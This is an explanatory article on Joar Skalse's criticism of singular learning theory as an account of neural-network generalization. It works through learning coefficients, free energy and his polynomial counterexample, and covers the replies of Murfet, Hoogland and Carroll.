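# Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory and the replies of its researchers

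## The puzzle of generalization and what singular learning theory proves

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with students and collaborators over about two decades. It describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. In the early 2020s a group of researchers interested in AI safety took it up, and some of their writing suggested that it explains why neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. Joar Skalse, who had worked on the same question some years before, disputed this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2023. He argued that SLT does not explain this success and that the map from a network's parameters to the functions they compute does. Daniel Murfet, then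 a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, Jesse Hoogland, Liam Carroll, Dmitry Vaintrob and others replied in the comments and in later writing, and the exchange was still going in spring 2026.

### Networks that fit noise

A trained model generalizes when it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Classical statistical learning theory explains this through limits on the class of functions a model can express. If the class is too small to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to a large sample is unlikely to be luck.

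Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that neural networks do not fit this account. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images both times. On test images it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent, about chance, after training on random labels. Both runs omitted the usual safeguards against overfitting, and adding them raised the true-label test score only to about 89 per cent. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

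The network and the training procedure stayed the same while the labels changed, so no property of those two alone can explain the difference in test scores. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a retrospective on LessWrong, explains that the older theory's capacity measures wrongly implied that no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on new data.

Skalse wrote that one would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 data points, to generalize very poorly, because about 450,000 degrees of freedom are left over. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, generalizes well. Skalse added that extra parameters tend to improve the network further but are likely to make the polynomial worse. A commenter objected that in many polynomial regression tasks, the error on new data falls again once the terms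 outnumber the data points, and keeps falling as more terms are added, a pattern called double descent. This removes the clean contrast between networks and other models. Polynomial regression is linear in its coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues had already noted that for linear models, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method of repeated small steps that lower the loss on random batches of data, ends at a solution with small coefficients. So a polynomial with more terms than data points need not generalize poorly, and how well it does depends on which of the many perfect fits the training procedure returns.

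The same goes for networks. Some of their parameters are redundant, but Skalse pointed out that the redundancy is too small to solve the puzzle, because a network can still fit random labels. The remaining explanation is inductive bias, a learner's preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish this preference from a restriction, which excludes some functions from the model class.

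Most proposed explanations hold that the preference is for simple functions. Skalse measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. (The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant.) The function that is always zero has a very short program, whereas a long table of random labels generally has no program much shorter than the table itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that the literature tends not to explain why simple functions should predict better. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole model class with generalization, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find no such theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Skalse conceded in the comments that the link between simplicity and generalization rests on the assumption that real problems mostly have low-complexity answers.

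### Counting the parameters that nearly fit

A model has a parameter space, the set of all settings of its parameters, and a function space, the set of all functions it can compute. The parameter-function map assigns each setting the function it produces. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and predicts y = abx. The setting a = 0.5, b = 0.4 gives the function 0.2x, and so does every other pair whose product is 0.2. Every pair in which a or b is zero gives the zero function.

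A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter space, and reweights each parameter setting by the probability it assigns to the observed data. The reweighted distribution is called the posterior. The learner predicts by averaging over all the settings, weighted by the posterior, rather than choosing one.

Suppose the true function is zero and the observations are noisy. K(w) is the average amount by which the log-loss of a parameter setting w exceeds that of the true distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In the toy model, K is a²b², up to a constant factor. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) uses this loss as the simplest singular example. It is zero along both axes of the square, so the perfect settings form a cross, and from any point of the cross one can move along an arm without changing the function. Degeneracy is this freedom to change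 parameters with little or no change in the loss. The loss a² + b², by contrast, is zero only at the centre and rises in every direction, as the losses of classical statistics do around their best setting.

For a² + b², the settings that nearly fit, meaning those with loss below t, form a disc of area πt. For a²b², they form a neighbourhood of the cross with area 4√t·(1 + ½ log(1/t)), where log is the natural logarithm. At t = 0.0001, the disc takes up about 0.008 per cent of the square and the neighbourhood about 5.6 per cent, some 700 times as much. Reducing t a further hundredfold shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the neighbourhood by a factor of only about 7.

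The general result concerns V(t), the prior probability of all settings with K(w) < t. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, sets out, for small t

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(−log t)^(m−1).

The number c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry, and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. In a regular model, where a single best setting sits at the bottom of a bowl that curves upward in every direction, λ is d/2 and m is 1. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often smaller, provided that the prior is positive at the degenerate settings. Watanabe notes that λ is instead at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics that is zero at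 singularities.

The proof depends on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. By this theorem, one can always change coordinates so that in each patch K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and the prior, multiplied by the factor by which the change stretches volume, behaves like u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate then has a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio over all patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. With a uniform prior, the loss a²b² already has this form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, which gives each a ratio of ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

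Murfet gave a rule of thumb for easier cases in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with Filan. If a loss in ten variables looks like a sum of only eight squares near some solution, two directions are free and the learning coefficient there is 8/2 = 4, compared with 5 for a regular model. The coefficient near one setting of the variables is called the local learning coefficient.

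### Free energy and prediction error

The free energy F_n of a model is minus the log of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to n observations. A low free energy means that the model as a whole predicted the data well. Watanabe proved that for large n

F_n ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded in probability as n grows. L is the average loss of the best setting on the observed data. The other two terms come from the volume law. Roughly speaking, n observations cannot rule out settings with K below 1/n, so one puts t = 1/n into V(t) and takes minus the log. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the same two terms as a code length: the price of telling a receiver which distribution in the model to use, precisely enough to encode n observations with it. The code assigns short descriptions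 to whatever occupies a large volume of that model's parameter space. Kolmogorov complexity also measures a description length, but it makes no reference to a network's parameters.

In the regular case the formula becomes nL + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to weigh a model's accuracy against its number of parameters. The BIC gives every parameter setting within a model the same penalty, so it can only help in choosing between models. Watanabe's formula also applies to separate regions within a model, each with its own λ. If two regions fit the data equally well and have λ values of 4 and 5, the posterior weight of the first relative to the second grows in proportion to n. A region that fits worse can still have more posterior weight while n is small. If its loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 1 lower, then, ignoring the bounded terms, it has more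 weight until n reaches about 650, after which the more accurate region has more.

The expected loss on the next observation equals the expected rise in free energy from n to n + 1. Since λ log n rises by about λ/n over that step, the expected Bayes generalization error, which is how far the averaged prediction's loss exceeds the best achievable loss, is about λ/n. For Murfet's ten-variable examples with 1,000 observations, that is 0.005 in the regular case and 0.004 in the degenerate one. This is the sort of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing elsewhere, though, as Levine stresses, "simpler" here means having a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

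The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution, that the loss be analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio be bounded by a multiple of K. This last condition holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and may fail when it cannot. The results are asymptotic and concern the Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by SGD. Because λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model and the prior, in practice one has to estimate it. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gave a way to do this without knowing the true distribution.

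### The two expositions of 2023

Most LessWrong readers learned of these theorems through two posts, and Skalse was criticizing the posts as much as the mathematics. The first, Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), attributes generalization to degeneracy. Some symmetries of a network are generic, meaning they exist at every setting of the weights. For instance, one can always swap two neurons. Hoogland found these uninteresting. Other symmetries exist only at particular settings, such as when a weight of zero leaves part of the network idle, and they let a network change its effective number of parameters during training. Hoogland described this as a kind of internal model selection and summarized the argument as "Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization".

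Watanabe proved only part of the chain. If "fewer parameters" means a smaller λ, the first link is close to a definition, and λ/n connects a smaller λ with better Bayesian prediction. None of his theorems connects a smaller λ with simpler functions in the everyday sense, which is the link Skalse attacked.

Hoogland was more guarded in the text than in the title, calling SLT a "promising route" to understanding generalization and apologizing for the clickbait. The largest doubt Hoogland raised was how Bayesian inference relates to SGD. Hoogland also granted that Bayes generalization error is not what practitioners mean by generalization error, and that real data never come from a distribution the model can represent exactly. Hoogland briefly dismissed two other objections, writing that it "seems unimportant" that ReLU networks are not analytic and, in reply to the worry that real datasets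 are finite, that a few trillion tokens of training text are closer to infinity than to zero.

Liam Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, set out the steps more carefully. Carroll first used the BIC to compare polynomials fitted to noisy data from a quadratic. A polynomial of degree 15 had the lowest loss, 0.9243 against 0.9283 for the quadratic, but a far worse BIC, 87.22 against 62.80 (lower is better). In a singular model, Carroll argued, the posterior makes this trade-off between loss and complexity by itself, among the regions of a single parameter space. Carroll's one-parameter example has the loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, which is zero at −1 and at 1. The loss behaves like a square near −1, where λ = ½, and like a fourth power near 1, where λ = ¼. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around 1 because λ is smaller there.

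Carroll concluded from λ ≤ d/2 that singular models generalize at least as well as regular models with the same number of parameters, and that this is why neural networks *can* generalize well. The conclusion covers all singular models, including useless ones, and Murfet later distinguished the question of how such models can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do. Carroll immediately qualified the conclusion with "...sort of", because nobody had shown that SGD ends up in the regions where the posterior concentrates. Carroll expected SGD and the posterior to agree in some sense, citing experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Skalse, but called a formal account a key open problem. When readers pressed the issue in the comments, Carroll added that SGD on the one-parameter example gets stuck in whichever basin is closer to its starting point.

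## Skalse's argument and the polynomial example

Skalse disputes the step from a small λ to a simple function. His general argument, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, is that to understand how a learning machine generalizes, one must understand its inductive bias. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameter space and its parameter-function map. Skalse argues that SLT abstracts away from both and therefore cannot explain generalization.

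The first step is hard to deny, because networks can fit random labels. The second is exactly true of a Bayesian learner, because the data affect the probability of a parameter setting only through the function it computes. If two functions fit the data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, which depend only on how much prior probability lies on the settings that compute each function. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the third step.

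Skalse also called SLT's generalization theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". He argued that it guarantees good generalization only relative to the machine's own implicit prior. That guarantee is of little use without separate grounds to think that this prior matches the problems the machine will meet. The λ/n formula for the expected error mostly supports this criticism. The formula holds for each fixed true distribution, so it is not an average over the machine's prior. But λ depends on the true distribution, and it is small when the prior puts a lot of volume close to that distribution. The machine therefore learns quickly when the truth is one that its prior and map already favour, and the formula does not show whether real problems are of that kind.

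A commenter answered that this is exactly the content of SLT and that it is not trivial. The commenter compared it to a photon taking the locally fastest route through a medium, whether or not that route is the simplest. Skalse replied that the result is non-trivial in that its proof takes many lines, but that it reveals little about how neural networks behave.

### Whether the theory ignores the map

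Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by the third step. The learning coefficient is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, so computing it requires taking the map into account. Forré could not tell whether Skalse was complaining that SLT ignores the map or that it uses the map in a complicated way. He found λ/n a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning. He compared it to the VC dimension, an older measure of a model class's capacity, but preferred that λ reflects the particular truth, prior and map, and describes the average case instead of the worst one. He granted that practitioners use SGD and care about finite samples, and thought Skalse should have opened with the gap between what they want and what SLT currently provides.

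Forré is right about the map. Skalse's own counterexample, described below, works only if λ depends on the map, and in a later comment Skalse wrote only that SLT "mostly" abstracts away from it. The criticism is stronger when applied to the prior. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the prior is smooth and everywhere positive, its form has no effect on λ or on the multiplicity m. Making the prior a million times denser around one function than around another would change neither number. It would affect the bounded term of the free energy formula, which the theory leaves unspecified and which matters most when data are few.

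A weaker version of the third step is defensible, namely that Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets their conditions, whether its bias is good or bad. The theorems alone therefore cannot explain why neural networks generalize better than other singular models. But Skalse's conclusion that SLT is "at its core unable" to explain generalization does not follow. Someone who calculated λ for networks on realistic data would be using facts about the networks' map, and could then use the theorems to predict error from those facts.

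### The fifteen-parameter polynomial

To show that a low λ need not mean a simple function, Skalse described a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The learning machine in Skalse's example can represent polynomials of degree up to four. It has more parameters than coefficients and its loss is analytic, so SLT applies. Skalse supposed a single data point, (1,1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all pass through. Intuitively, the constant 1 is the best guess because it is the simplest. But Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest RLCT, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around 1. The machine would then be biased towards complex functions and should generalize worse than a plain polynomial with one parameter per coefficient.

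This is the corrected version. In the first version, the data point was (0,0), the constant term was θ₁ alone, and x⁴ was multiplied by the product of five parameters. Murfet pointed out that a great many parameter settings compute the zero function, which passes through (0,0), and was unsure whether that function or x⁴ had the lower RLCT. Skalse then moved the data point to (1,1). Another commenter objected that the constant solution now had 14 degrees of freedom, since one could vary any other parameter, and so had "by far" the lowest RLCT. Skalse agreed that the parameters were the wrong way around and reversed them.

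Neither correction included a calculation of λ. The calculation below, which is not Skalse's, uses only standard rules and shows that the claim is still wrong as worded.

Assume that the observations have normally distributed noise of fixed size. Then K, the excess loss, is proportional to the average squared difference between f and the true function. If all the data are at x = 1, K is proportional to

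(θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)².

The quantity in brackets always changes when θ₁ does, so the perfect settings form a smooth 14-dimensional surface, and the loss rises quadratically in the one direction that leads off it. This gives λ = ½ and m = 1 at every solution, so λ does not rank the solutions for Skalse's data. The settings for x⁴ and for 1 lie on the same surface, and lowering θ₁ from 1 to 0 while raising the last product from 0 to 1, for instance, moves between them without changing the loss.

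λ can reflect the difference between the functions only if the data distinguish them. Five distinct inputs are enough, because two different polynomials of degree four or less cannot agree at five points. K then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that replacing K with such a sum does not change λ or m. Lin also proves that when the terms of the sum involve separate parameters, their λ values add up, and so do their values of m − 1.

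Each coefficient of the polynomial has its own parameters, so one can treat the five separately:

- If the true coefficient is zero and the model writes it as a product of k parameters, the squared error is the square of that product. For k = 2 this is the cross-shaped loss a²b² of the earlier toy model, with λ = ½ and m = 2. In general λ = ½ and m = k.
- If the true coefficient is 1, the settings that give it form a smooth surface, with λ = ½ and m = 1 however many parameters the product has.

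Each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to λ, so λ = 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴, the constant 1 or any other polynomial in the class. An ordinary quartic with five free coefficients also has λ = 5/2, so the ten additional parameters do not change the leading term of the expected error, 5/(2n).

Only the multiplicity m differs. If the truth is x⁴, the four products must all vanish, so m = 1 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 11. If the truth is 1, the product of five no longer has to vanish, so m = 1 + (1 + 2 + 3) = 7. For x³, x² and x, m is 10, 9 and 8. A larger m means more prior volume near the solution. By the volume law, the settings with K below a small threshold t take up a factor of order (log 1/t)⁴ more of the prior around x⁴ than around 1.

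Skalse was right that the machine favours x⁴ over 1, and the five functions come out in the intended order, highest power first. But they all have the same RLCT, and the bias shows up only in the second number, which has a much weaker effect. Counting the parameters that can be changed individually without changing the function is a poor guide here. At the most degenerate setting for x⁴, there are 14 such parameters. For the constant 1 there are 9, because changing θ₁ or any factor of the last product on its own changes the function. Yet in both cases the perfect settings form sheets of only ten dimensions. At the most degenerate point, 120 of these sheets cross for x⁴ and 24 for 1.

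The same calculation explains the problem with the first version. The zero function makes all the products vanish and has m = 11 in either arrangement, so no function in the class is more degenerate. As long as the data allowed the zero function, the example could not show a preference for complexity. When the data point was moved but the products were still reversed, the constant 1 had m = 11 and x⁴ had m = 7, the opposite of what Skalse wanted. The commenter who noticed this had the order right but, like Skalse, mistakenly attributed it to the RLCT.

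Skalse added that one could straightforwardly extend the example to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. This fails if the products keep getting longer in the same pattern. A polynomial with k coefficients then uses k(k+1)/2 parameters, so 500,000 parameters provide only about 1,000 coefficients, and 50,000 points at distinct inputs would determine them all. Such a machine could not fit random labels, so its generalization would not be a puzzle. The polynomial would have more coefficients than data points only if the products averaged fewer than ten parameters each.

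### The same functions with opposite coefficients

Murfet had suggested granting that some simple model would do what Skalse wanted, whatever the facts about this one, and Skalse accepted that as a fair statement of the argument. Such a model is easy to find, and two parameters are enough. Let

f(x) = u³ + v·x⁴,

with data at two or more inputs of different size. If the truth is x⁴, then u must be 0 and v must be 1, and K behaves like u⁶ + (v−1)². By Lin's rules a sixth power contributes 1/6 and a square ½, so λ = 2/3. If the truth is the constant 1, then u must be 1 and v must be 0. Near u = 1, the cube rises at an ordinary rate, both terms behave like squares, and λ = 1. The more complex function now has the lower learning coefficient, as Skalse's argument requires.

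Now move the cube to the other parameter:

f(x) = u + v³·x⁴.

The two values swap, so λ is 1 for x⁴ and 2/3 for the constant. Yet both models can express exactly the same functions, since every real number has a real cube root. In the comments, Skalse called it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low RLCT, because the same function can have a high or low RLCT depending on the architecture, as it does in these two models.

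λ depends on the true distribution, so the values 2/3 and 1 describe two different learning problems. To reach an expected error of 0.001, the first model needs about 670 observations if the truth is x⁴ and about 1,000 if it is the constant. The formula λ/n is correct in both cases, but it gives a lower error for x⁴ than for the constant, which a person would call simpler.

The prior volumes also show the difference between the polynomial and the two-parameter models. If each parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the prior volume is the fraction of settings that bring every coefficient within a given tolerance of its target.

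| Model | λ and m if the truth is x⁴ | λ and m if the truth is 1 | Prior volume near x⁴ relative to 1, tolerance 0.01 | The same, tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartic, five free coefficients | 5/2, 1 | 5/2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skalse's polynomial | 5/2, 11 | 5/2, 7 | about 51 | about 250 |
| u³ + v·x⁴ | 2/3, 1 | 1, 1 | about 65 | about 1,400 |
| u + v³·x⁴ | 1, 1 | 2/3, 1 | about 1/65 | about 1/1,400 |

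At the coarse tolerance, Skalse's polynomial is nearly as biased as the model with the cube, although λ reflects the bias of only one of them. As the tolerance shrinks, a difference in λ makes the ratio grow as a power of the inverse tolerance, while a difference in m makes it grow only as a power of the logarithm of the inverse tolerance. After the single observation (1,1), the polynomial machine would still assign about 50 times as much posterior probability near x⁴ as near 1, whereas the ordinary quartic would assign them equal probability. For this amount of data, Skalse's prediction that the machine does worse than the ordinary quartic is sound if the constant is the better guess. The prediction depends on the prior and the map, as the second step of the argument requires, and not on λ.

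### What both sides accepted

One commenter did not see how the example counted against SLT. If networks in fact learn functions that are simple as measured by the RLCT, the commenter wrote, then SLT is the better theory of them, and the example is a criticism only if networks are known to prefer functions of low Kolmogorov complexity instead. Skalse answered that networks typically do learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, or they would not generalize. The polynomial, he said, meets all of SLT's assumptions but would generalize badly from little data, so the theorems that appear to prove good generalization must prove something else.

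Carroll liked the example but called it "quite pathological" and expected the RLCT and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice. As evidence, Carroll cited a small network in which the posterior put more weight on a one-node solution than on a two-node one. Skalse agreed that the polynomial was "definitely pathological" and that low λ was almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. Hoogland also thought the example pathological, because of its kind of symmetry, and Skalse told Hoogland that it was artificial and cherry-picked to make a point as simply as possible. But Skalse still argued that the mathematics of SLT does not establish the correlation between low λ and simplicity, and that anyone who wants to derive the inductive bias of networks has to add further assumptions.

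The examples show that no theorem covering all singular models can link a low λ to a simple function, because one can reverse the link by changing how the coefficients depend on the parameters. The two-parameter pair shows this more cleanly than the polynomial. Such theorems do exist for particular families of models, such as factor analysis, which explains the correlations among p observed variables by a few hidden factors. Drton and colleagues proved that if a model has k factors and the truth has r, then, except in special cases of the truth, λ = (p(k+2) + r(p−k+1))/4. In a three-factor model of ten variables, λ is therefore lower when the truth is simpler. It is 12.5 if the truth has no factors and rises by 2 with each factor, to 18.5 for three.

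Shallow neural networks show something similar. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a bound on λ that depends on how many hidden units are needed to represent the true function. For a network with one input, one output, three hidden units, six weights and the smooth activation function swish, the formula puts λ at no more than 1 if the true function is zero. If representing the true function takes all three units, the data generally determine all six weights, and λ is 3, as in a regular model. Needing fewer hidden units is only one kind of simplicity, and these networks are much smaller than the ones that raised the puzzle. But people use the map of neural networks in practice, while Skalse chose the polynomial's map to make a point, so the polynomial is not evidence about the networks' map either way.

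## What the theory's researchers concede and what they defend

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet split the puzzle of generalization into two questions rather than defend a general link between a low λ and a simple function. The general question is how a model with very many parameters can generalize at all, when criteria such as the BIC penalize every parameter. The specific question is why neural networks, among all such models, generalize well in practice.

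Murfet thinks SLT comes close to settling the general question. Researchers still need to show that the limit of infinitely many observations is appropriate in practice, that Bayesian generalization error tracks the test error of networks trained by SGD, and that technical conditions such as the bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio hold where they matter. Murfet hoped others would work on these points but no longer found the general question mysterious enough to pursue them himself. Skalse agreed about the general question, though he had never thought it very mysterious. He wrote that the number of parameters hardly matters to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, because it gives some prior probability to every computable model.

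Murfet conceded almost everything on the specific question. An answer has to contain some fact about neural networks that is not true of singular models in general, and SLT included few such facts. These were old results on λ for networks with the tanh activation function, newer bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded no matter how many layers are added. Murfet said these were far from enough. Nobody understood what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" his criticism, and he added a note to his post directing readers to Murfet's explanation.

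### How the theory had been presented

The two sides argued longer over the expository posts of 2023. Murfet found nothing to object to in their text. Skalse pointed to Carroll's title, which states that neural networks obey Occam's razor, and to Hoogland's argument that singularities lead to better generalization. He noted that neither post separates the two questions. Murfet answered that networks do obey Occam's razor in Carroll's sense, because the free energy formula applies to them. Skalse asked whether his polynomial would then obey it too. By Carroll's definition it does, so the definition cannot explain why networks do better than the polynomial.

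Murfet called Skalse's broader criticism of the messaging fair. People at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere had believed that SLT somehow resolved the specific question, and Murfet said that misleading readers did "a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Carroll was less apologetic and thought it reasonable to catch readers' attention first and explain the details later, because almost nobody had heard of SLT when the posts appeared.

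Carroll also suggested retitling Skalse's post "My Criticism of SLT Proponents", and counted himself among those proponents. He noted that Watanabe states his theorems precisely, proves them, and makes no claims about deep learning in practice. Skalse agreed completely and disputed only how much the theorems matter for understanding deep learning.

Hoogland's next long post on generalization, published on 30 November 2023, eleven days after Skalse's, was more careful. Hoogland argued, as Carroll had, that the posterior's automatic trade-off between accuracy and complexity explains why networks are *able* to generalize. It does not explain why any low-loss solutions should have a low λ. Hoogland wrote that explaining this seems to require a better understanding of natural data and of what is special about network architecture.

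The stronger reading persisted after these corrections. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post of 30 April 2026, listed the success of SGD on networks with very many parameters among the things theory had yet to explain. A commenter asked whether SLT had already explained this, and Murfet replied that it had not. Murfet said that SLT gives a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, and that this would have spared theorists years of confusion. But Murfet added that Bayesian learning is not SGD, and that showing generalization is possible does not explain why it happens. Murfet did expect the posterior to govern much of what SGD does, but left that to future work.

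### The error formula

What Murfet defends is that SLT turns the specific question into a better one. The λ/n formula describes a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior, whereas engineers use one trained network. The Gibbs generalization error is closer to their situation. It is the expected loss of a learner that draws a single parameter setting at random from the posterior and predicts with that. For large n it is approximately

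L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the settings in the posterior disagree about the data. To obtain it, one takes the variance across the posterior of the log-probability of each observation, adds these variances up, and halves the expected total. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2. With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, a single draw then exceeds the best loss by about 0.010, twice the excess of the averaged prediction.

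The question becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Murfet did not claim to know much about the answer. Skalse did not object to reducing the problem to this question and called the reduction relevant and non-trivial, but thought studying the parameter-function map gets much closer to a solution.

The reduction is useful because researchers can estimate λ and ν without a test set. It also distinguishes failures due to a high L₀ from those due to a high λ. If labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, no predictor can have an average log-loss below log 10, about 2.30, so L₀ is high whatever λ is. But the reduction doesn't explain why λ should be low for natural data, which is much the same question Skalse was asking.

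One commenter sketched an answer within SLT. Suppose a network three units wide generated the data, and a network four units wide is fitted to them. The spare unit can have the same input weights as another unit and share its output in any proportion, or it can have zero output weight, which leaves its input weights free to vary. These freedoms lower λ, in line with Kurumadani's bound, so a network learns data from a smaller network more easily. Skalse objected that this seems to assume that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks match the world better than large ones do. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if networks favour functions that a small network can compute, which he thought was not hard to justify. The sketch supplies a fact about networks, as Murfet required, but it still assumes the fact about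 the world, as Skalse's own account does.

### Learning coefficient as information cost

Skalse's post describes λ as an effective number of parameters. λ measures how much more information it takes to specify a setting with K below 1/(n+1) once one has a setting with K below 1/n. The size of the region a solution occupies in parameter space affects only the bounded term of the free energy. If the λ log n term merely favoured solutions that occupy large regions, Murfet wrote, the formula would add little to the classical story. Murfet was addressing a version of a suspicion that Skalse's description might raise, which is that SLT only restates the BIC's preference for fewer parameters with a better way of counting them.

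Under the volume law, halving the tolerance t multiplies the volume of acceptable settings by 2^(−λ), apart from the logarithmic factor, so specifying an acceptable setting takes λ more bits. Reducing the tolerance from 1/n to 1/(n+1) adds about λ/n nats, which is also the expected Bayes generalization error. In Carroll's one-parameter example, λ is ¼ instead of ½ at w = 1, even though the solution is an isolated point with no redundancy, so counting unused parameters would not give this value.

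A small calculation, not Murfet's, shows how poorly λ can indicate a region's size. Suppose a model with one parameter and a uniform prior has two separate solutions. The loss is u² at a distance u from the first and 1,000,000·u⁴ at a distance u from the second. At a tolerance of 0.01, the region of acceptable loss is 0.2 wide around the first solution and 0.02 wide around the second. But λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second, so the second region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls, and the two are equally wide at a tolerance of one millionth. Murfet is right that the formula eventually gives more weight to the region that was ten times smaller at a tolerance of 0.01, but the other region holds more of the posterior until there are about 900,000 observations.

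Skalse replied that he also thought of λ as a local kind of flatness, not as the size of a large region, so their views on this point were closer than Murfet had supposed.

Murfet relied on the same reading when he contrasted λ with Kolmogorov complexity, which is an absolute measure. On this reading, λ measures how hard it is, per observation, to improve a nearly correct setting within a given model, so it is relative to the model and refers to a search. Murfet readily imagined a learner for which refining a setting near the zero function is prohibitively hard and refining one near x² is easy. Skalse said this was exactly the point of his example.

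In other comments Murfet goes further, arguing that only the processes that produce better approximations to a parameter are real, and that the genuine measures of complexity are those that determine the resources those processes require. Murfet also thinks that the common intuition that networks prefer short descriptions comes from regular models, where a low description length does go with a low free energy, and that it misleads people about networks. Murfet does not claim to know what the networks' bias is, but guesses that it is more complex than description length. Murfet and Skalse do disagree on this point, and experiments could provide evidence about it.

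### Whether large-sample theorems matter

Skalse's other main objection is that SLT describes learning from unlimited data, where generalization was never a mystery. He cited a theorem based on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. If a learner picks the classifier with the lowest training error, a constant times (d/ε²)(1 + log(1/δ)) examples are enough for its true error to be within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem holds for any data distribution and covers neural networks with finite d.

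The theorem is of little use at realistic sizes. A network that can fit every labelling of 50,000 images has a d of at least 50,000. With ε = 0.1, the factor d/ε² alone is at least 5 million, a hundred times the number of images. When a reader objected that such bounds are far too loose to count as a "fully adequate" account, Skalse replied that he meant only the case where there is enough data that the inductive bias no longer matters.

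Skalse also expected theorems about infinite data to be weaker versions of general results like the VC theorem. That is not quite right for λ/n, because neither result implies the other. The VC theorem gives a worst-case upper bound that holds at every sample size n. SLT gives the leading term of the error itself for a particular true distribution, but not how large n must be before the other terms stop mattering.

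Murfet shared some of the worry and called the infinite-data limit one of the main question marks over SLT as a theory of deep learning, but held that only experiments can show whether an asymptotic formula works at a given size. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly low n in a small toy network. Whether it would still be informative for large language models was an open question.

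SLT's supporters hoped that the posterior would concentrate at the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss cross, so that they could understand a network by studying a few such points. To support his objection, Skalse gave the example of a two-parameter loss, min(|x|,|y|). Its valleys are the two axes, which cross at the origin, yet a random walk among the low-loss settings spends little time there. This loss is not analytic, but neither is the loss of a ReLU network.

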